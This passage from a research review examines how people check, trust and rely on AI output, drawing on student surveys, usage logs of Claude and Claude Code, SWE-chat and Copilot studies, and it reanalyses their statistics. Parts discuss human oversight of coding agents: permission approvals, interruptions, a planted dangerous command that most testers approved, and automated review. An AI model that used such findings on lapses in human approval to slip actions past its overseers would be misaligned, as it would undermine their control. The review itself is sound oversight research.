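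People gave reasons for not thinking critically that went well beyond a lack of AI literacy. In their answers, 83 people mentioned trusting or relying on the AI, 55 said the task was trivial, 44 said they lacked time, and 11 said checking was not their job. Fifty-eight had trouble inspecting the output, for example because they didn't know the subject. A course on how LLMs work might help some of those who trusted or relied on the AI, but it wouldn't help people who lacked time, such as a salesperson with a daily quota.

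Lee and colleagues did not measure AI literacy. Their closest measure was confidence in evaluating the AI's output, which resembles items in self-rating scales. People who reported more confidence also reported more critical thinking, but as with other self-ratings, they may not have been any better at finding errors.

### Four types of reliance among student writers

Hossain (2026), in *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, asked about AI literacy in a survey of 382 students at one US public university. He wanted to distinguish how students rely on LLMs from how much they rely on them. Each student rated 20 statements about their habits, and he assigned each student to the type of reliance on which they scored highest.

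| Type | How the student uses an LLM | Share of students |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | For chosen purposes, verifying and evaluating its output | 34.3% |
| Instrumental | For limited jobs such as outlining, rephrasing or summarising | 30.9% |
| Dialogic | As a partner for developing ideas over several exchanges | 30.4% |
| Dependent | To do the writing, with little checking or revision | 4.5% |

Students with higher AI literacy were more likely to be Strategic than any other type, and those with more prior exposure to LLMs were less likely to be. Both differences were largest between Dependent and Strategic students. Hossain reports that each extra point of literacy on a seven-point scale multiplied the odds of being Dependent instead of Strategic by 0.11, while each extra point of exposure multiplied them by 6.83.

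Both figures overstate the separate effects. The literacy score appears to be the average of the exposure scale and a six-question scale of knowledge and skills, since its mean of 4.48 is halfway between theirs (4.03 and 4.92). Exposure therefore enters the model twice. If we separate the two scales, an extra point of knowledge and skills cuts the odds to about a third, and an extra point of exposure multiplies them by about 2.3. Both effects keep their direction, but only 17 students were Dependent, so these smaller figures are still very uncertain.

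The two scales also contain similar items. One literacy item is "I can detect errors and bias in AI-generated content", and one Strategic item is "I verify facts in AI-generated text against authoritative sources." Hossain based some of the Strategic items on Long and Magerko's AI literacy framework. Students who see themselves as careful will agree with both items, which would create a correlation between literacy and Strategic use regardless of what they do in practice.

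Part of the apparent link between exposure and less careful use may also be a difference between users and non-users. In answers to an open question, 47 of 361 students said that they refused to use AI on principle. According to Hossain, such students look like low-intensity Strategic users in the survey data. If most of them ended up in that group, they would make up about a third of its 131 members, and they would have little exposure because they avoid AI.

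The interviews suggest that experience can also teach caution. All 14 students Hossain interviewed had come across invented citations, and they had learned to verify mostly through trial and error rather than from teachers. Some said they had gone from depending on AI to using it more carefully over several terms. These accounts rely on memory, and the students tended to attribute dependent use to their earlier selves or to other students, so the improvement may look larger than it was.

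Knowing the risks may not be enough either. In *Are students dependent on AI in writing courses?*, Liu, Zhuang and Wang (2026) interviewed eight students in China who were aware of the risks of AI but still had strong reasons to use it, including academic stress, their peers' example, and unclear rules.

### How the same behaviour can produce different correlations

Tully and colleagues found that people who scored higher on a test of AI literacy reported using AI less, with a correlation of −.28. In Hossain's survey, people rated their own literacy, and the spreads of the scores imply that these ratings correlated with prior exposure at about +.5. The surveys also differed in their participants and questions, but the type of literacy measure could explain the opposite results. Frequent use can make people feel knowledgeable without teaching them the answers to a test, and self-rated and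 tested literacy barely correlate, so one can rise with use while the other falls.

Reported checking can also differ from actual checking. Suppose everyone checks 30% of an AI's answers, but people who have taken an AI course say they check half because they know they should. A survey would then show 20 percentage points more checking among people who took the course, even though the course changed only what they say. Surveys could also err in the opposite direction. In Ren's experiment, students who rated their AI literacy higher judged the AI's influence on them more accurately, so such people might report lapses that others don't notice. *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that relatively few studies combine people's everyday AI habits with an objective measure of their unaided reasoning, and even studies that did so would not show how often people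 check.

People with more literacy may also give AI different work. In Study 7, the tasks that people preferred to give AI depended on their literacy. Suppose everyone checks 80% of factual answers and 20% of rewritten emails. If factual questions make up 70% of what literate people ask and 30% of what others ask, literate people will check 62% of all their answers (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20) and others 38%, even though the two groups behave identically on any given task. If literate people instead used AI for emails more than others did, the same habits would make them appear to check less. Lee and colleagues adjusted for whether the AI created something, supplied information or gave advice, but those categories are broad enough to put a birthday message and a legal letter together.

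Surveys that question people only once also can't show whether trust or familiarity came first. People who already trust AI may be more likely to keep using it, and so become familiar with it. Suppose 100 people try a chatbot. Half trust it and check 20% of its answers, and half distrust it and check 60%. A year later, 40 of the trusting people and 10 of the distrustful ones use it every day. The daily users check 28% of answers on average and the others check 52% of the few they still get, although nobody has changed how often they check. In a survey taken then, experience would appear to make people careless. Lee and colleagues surveyed only weekly users, so their sample excluded people who had given up AI because they distrusted it.

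The link between confidence in AI and less critical thinking could also arise because people who rarely check AI output discover few errors and so stay confident. A survey by Gerlich of 666 people in the UK, which Hossain cites, found a correlation of −.68 between use of AI tools and critical thinking. Here too, using AI may weaken people's critical thinking, but people who dislike thinking hard may also use AI more.

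Reverse causation could have weakened the result in Study 3, where frequent users of AI scored lower on a literacy test. Using AI may teach people about it, which would raise frequent users' scores. Tully and colleagues therefore regard reported use as a conservative test of their claim. But their participants may also have differed in how many AI tools they recognised as AI, or in how well they remembered using them. Researchers could settle more of this by testing people before they start using AI, then tracking what they use it for and which answers they check.

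## Records of how new and experienced users behave

Unlike surveys, usage logs record some of what people do, such as challenging an answer or stopping an agent mid-task. Much of the evidence on experience comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic studied its own products, mostly used Claude models to label the conversations, and has a commercial interest in showing that experienced users stay in control.

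### Questioning and fact-checking in ordinary chats

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. A Claude model labelled each conversation for 11 behaviours, including questioning the AI's reasoning and checking facts.

People questioned Claude's reasoning in about 16% of these conversations. They did so in about 18% of the conversations where they built on earlier answers, which made up 86% of the total, and in about 3% of the rest. These rates are calculated from two figures: users were 5.6 times as likely to question the reasoning when they built on earlier answers, and Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* gives the gap as 14.7 percentage points. The conversations where users built on earlier answers may have been longer, which would give users more chances to question something.

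The rate across all chats is probably lower, because Anthropic included only conversations with several exchanges. The sample therefore excludes people who take the first answer and leave, which is the plainest form of uncritical acceptance.

About 12% of the conversations involved an "artifact", such as a document, an app or a piece of code. In these, users gave more instructions than in other conversations but evaluated the output less. They were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts, 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, and 3.1 points less likely to question the reasoning (about 13% compared with 16%). They questioned the reasoning less even though they revised and built on the output more, which normally goes with more questioning.

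A finished look may discourage people from checking AI output. People may also check it in ways the chat log would not show. For example, someone who asks Claude for a loan calculator can test it with a loan whose repayments they already know. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility, and also that accuracy may matter less for some artifacts. It had not yet compared new and experienced users on these behaviours.

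### Approving an agent's actions and interrupting it

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users could also interrupt it while it was working.

| Behaviour | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
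| Approve all actions automatically | about 20% of sessions | over 40% of sessions |
| Interrupt the agent | 5% of turns | about 9% of turns |

A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next. The figures for automatic approval compare users with fewer than 50 sessions to users with about 750.

Experienced users approve the agent's actions automatically more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. Automatic approval alone would suggest that experience makes people careless. Anthropic attributes both increases to a change in how people supervise the agent. A new user who approves every step can refuse a bad command before it runs, so they have little need to interrupt. An experienced user might let the agent repair a login page without approving each step, then stop it when they notice it has started editing the payment system.

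Interruptions could also have risen because more sessions used automatic approval, without anyone becoming more watchful. Automatic approval went from 20% to 40% of sessions, while interruptions went from 5% to 9% of turns. The change of settings could explain the whole rise if people interrupted 1% of turns when approving each step and 21% when approving automatically. Such a large gap seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the rise. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

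Users also interrupt for reasons other than catching an error. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the user found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and in 7%, the user had received enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons, they supply context or corrections by interrupting in about 3% of turns. We can't tell whether that covers most of the errors or very few, because Anthropic didn't measure how many turns contained an error.

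People may also intervene less because the AI is performing better. Among Anthropic staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Interruptions are only a small part of how users object. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, but once the agent had finished, they pushed back about 46% of the time by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Anthropic reported that Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, but *SWE-chat* found the opposite.

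Baumann and colleagues also looked at the code that users kept. Users pushed back about equally often whether the agent wrote nearly all the code or shared the work with them. But when the agent wrote nearly all of it, users kept more of its lines (65% compared with 56%), and the code they kept introduced about three times as many security flaws per line. Frequent objections therefore did not stop users from accepting flawed code. An automatic scanner counted the flaws. People may also use agents differently for different kinds of project. The study did not compare new and experienced users.

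### How well people catch errors when approving each step

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that approving each step catches few errors, so users who stop doing it may lose little protection. Users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. The 97% alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests are for safe, routine commands.

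A test with a planted error is more informative. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding project and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, as one would expect if repetition makes approval automatic. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the consequences than ordinary users would.

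Researchers can't tell from logs of approvals whether users who start rejecting more requests are catching more of the dangerous ones. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 requests are dangerous. Users who reject 3% of all requests and catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones will reject 300 requests, of which one or two are dangerous. If they later reject 400, they might catch all ten dangerous requests or no more than before.

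Experienced users who turn on automatic approval may therefore lose little protection, but this doesn't show that watching and interrupting works better. Anthropic used the test to argue for automated review of the agent's actions, and in August 2026 it began making this the default for most subscribers. The February comparison of new and experienced users therefore describes a choice that many users no longer face in the same form.

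### Whether people change or different people stay

The experienced users in Anthropic's comparison may have differed from the newer users from the start. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February 2026 had averaged about five sessions a day. People who tried Claude Code a few times and gave up appear only among the newer users.

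The same problem affects a comparison of people who use Claude for all kinds of tasks. In *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier worked back and forth with Claude more than newer users and were less likely to hand over whole tasks. Their conversations were also about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, or about 3 points among people doing the same kind of task. Anthropic notes that the comparison leaves out people who had stopped using Claude, who may have had worse results.

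Success is also a poor measure of whether users catch errors, because a Claude model judged it from the conversation. A conversation in which the user accepts an invented citation and says thank you may look more successful than one in which the user notices the invention and complains.

Hicke and Tomlinson (*Adopt ≠ Adapt*, 2026) avoided this problem by following the same roughly 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot over six months in 2024. From early on, heavy users wrote more complex messages and seemed to complete more tasks than light users. Individuals changed little, with their messages becoming 6% to 10% more complex and their rate of completed tasks rising by 2% at most. The differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as these changes.

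Hicke and Tomlinson did not measure how much people checked the AI's output, so people may still have checked less as they gained experience. But their result is a good reason not to assume that experience causes the differences between new and experienced users. Approval settings may also change more easily than writing habits, since a user has to switch on automatic approval only once.

Other long-term records are also mixed. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, argue that people with similar exposure to LLMs can develop different understanding and skills, because each person learns from their own sequence of experiences. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) examines the ChatGPT histories of 300 people from December 2022 to January 2026. Over that period, they raised a growing variety of topics and disclosed more kinds of personal data, which the paper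 interprets as growing trust and reliance. The Copilot users, by contrast, came to use the chatbot for a narrower range of things. Wider use and greater openness may reflect more trust, but people who tell a chatbot about their health can still check its medical advice.

Knowledge of the task may matter more than time spent with the tool, as several of the experiments also suggested. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Among sessions with apparent novices, 15% ended in success backed by evidence such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% for users with intermediate or greater expertise in the task. However, Claude judged expertise partly by what users asked it to verify and whether they corrected it, so the result may partly mean that people who check and correct Claude succeed more often, whatever else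 they know. Code with a hidden defect can also pass its tests and count as a success.

### Students who followed or ignored ChatGPT

Anthropic's logs don't show whether each answer was true. Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Students Rely on AI?*, tried to check this in 315 conversations in which 182 students at a US university used GPT-4 to help with quiz questions. The study took place in autumn 2023, when few students knew ChatGPT well. GPT-4o labelled whether ChatGPT's answers were right and relevant, and whether the student followed them.

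| ChatGPT's answer | Conversations | Student followed it | Student did not follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and relevant | 212 | 131 (62%) | 81 (38%) |
| Right but irrelevant | 47 | 2 (4%) | 45 (96%) |
| Wrong | 56 | 30 (54%) | 26 (46%) |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that students did not over-rely on ChatGPT, because more of them ignored good advice and failed (46 cases) than followed bad advice and failed (14 cases). The 14 covers both wrong advice and advice that was right but irrelevant, since the paper calls following either kind "inappropriate reliance". It relies on a table that gives 1 case of following irrelevant advice. The table's note gives 46, but only 1 fits the total of 315.

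These counts leave out cases where students reached the right answer anyway. With those cases included, students followed wrong advice 30 times and ignored right, relevant advice 81 times. Following wrong advice was still rarer, but mainly because students received less wrong advice. They followed 54% of the wrong advice and 62% of the right, relevant advice. They were therefore only slightly better than chance at telling the two apart (d′ of about 0.2), and with only 56 pieces of wrong advice, even this difference could easily be due to chance.

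GPT-4o's labels are also uncertain. Students who followed advice labelled wrong got the quiz question right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for those who followed advice labelled right and relevant. Some of the errors in the advice may have been minor, or GPT-4o may have misjudged some answers. If it mislabelled one answer in ten, about half of the 56 answers labelled wrong would have been right.

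*Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 500 conversations from university courses. Students mainly sought answers in 92% of conversations with an unrestricted chatbot and 66.5% of those with AI tools designed to support learning. But students who ask for an answer may have already solved the problem and want to compare answers. The analysis did not cover whether the chatbots' and tools' answers were correct or whether students checked them.

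The effect of experience is also hard to measure because exams get closer as students gain experience over a semester. With the optional tools in the study, students' messages became much shorter during assessment periods, and one tool had about 60% of its semester's use in a single exam week. A researcher who compared September with December could therefore mistake the effect of a deadline for the effect of experience.

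### Everyday and experimental error rates

About 18% of the conversations in the field study by Zheng and colleagues contained a wrong answer, well below the 30% to 50% common in experiments. This difference can reverse a conclusion about students even when their behavior is the same. The table leaves out irrelevant answers and assumes students follow 62% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones.

| Per 100 answers | Field study (21 wrong) | Experiment (50 wrong) |
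|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers followed | 11 | 27 |
| Right answers ignored | 30 | 19 |

In the field study, the students seem too reluctant to use AI. In the experiment, the same students seem too willing to follow it.

People may also be less alert when errors are rare. In Anthropic's test, each session contained one dangerous command, and 86% of testers approved it. The Estonian pupils saw far more errors, since half of ChatGPT's solutions were wrong, and they accepted only about half of the wrong ones. The tasks were too different for a fair comparison, but experiments with many errors may well overstate how vigilant people are in ordinary use.

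Rare errors also make a low rate of checking harder to interpret. Suppose someone checks 16 out of 100 answers at random and a check always exposes an error. If 50 of the answers are wrong, they accept 42 errors on average. If 2 are wrong, they accept fewer than 2. They miss 84% of the errors in both cases, but checking so little may be sensible when only 2 answers are wrong, as the simple model of checking effort implies. It would be more sensible if they chose the 16 answers with the most at stake, but a count of checks doesn't show which answers they chose.

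Researchers could learn more by identifying the wrong answers in a sample of real conversations and asking users what they did with them. This would take a large sample. If 2% of answers were wrong, researchers would have to check about 10,000 to find 200 errors, and far more to compare new users with experienced ones on the same kinds of task.
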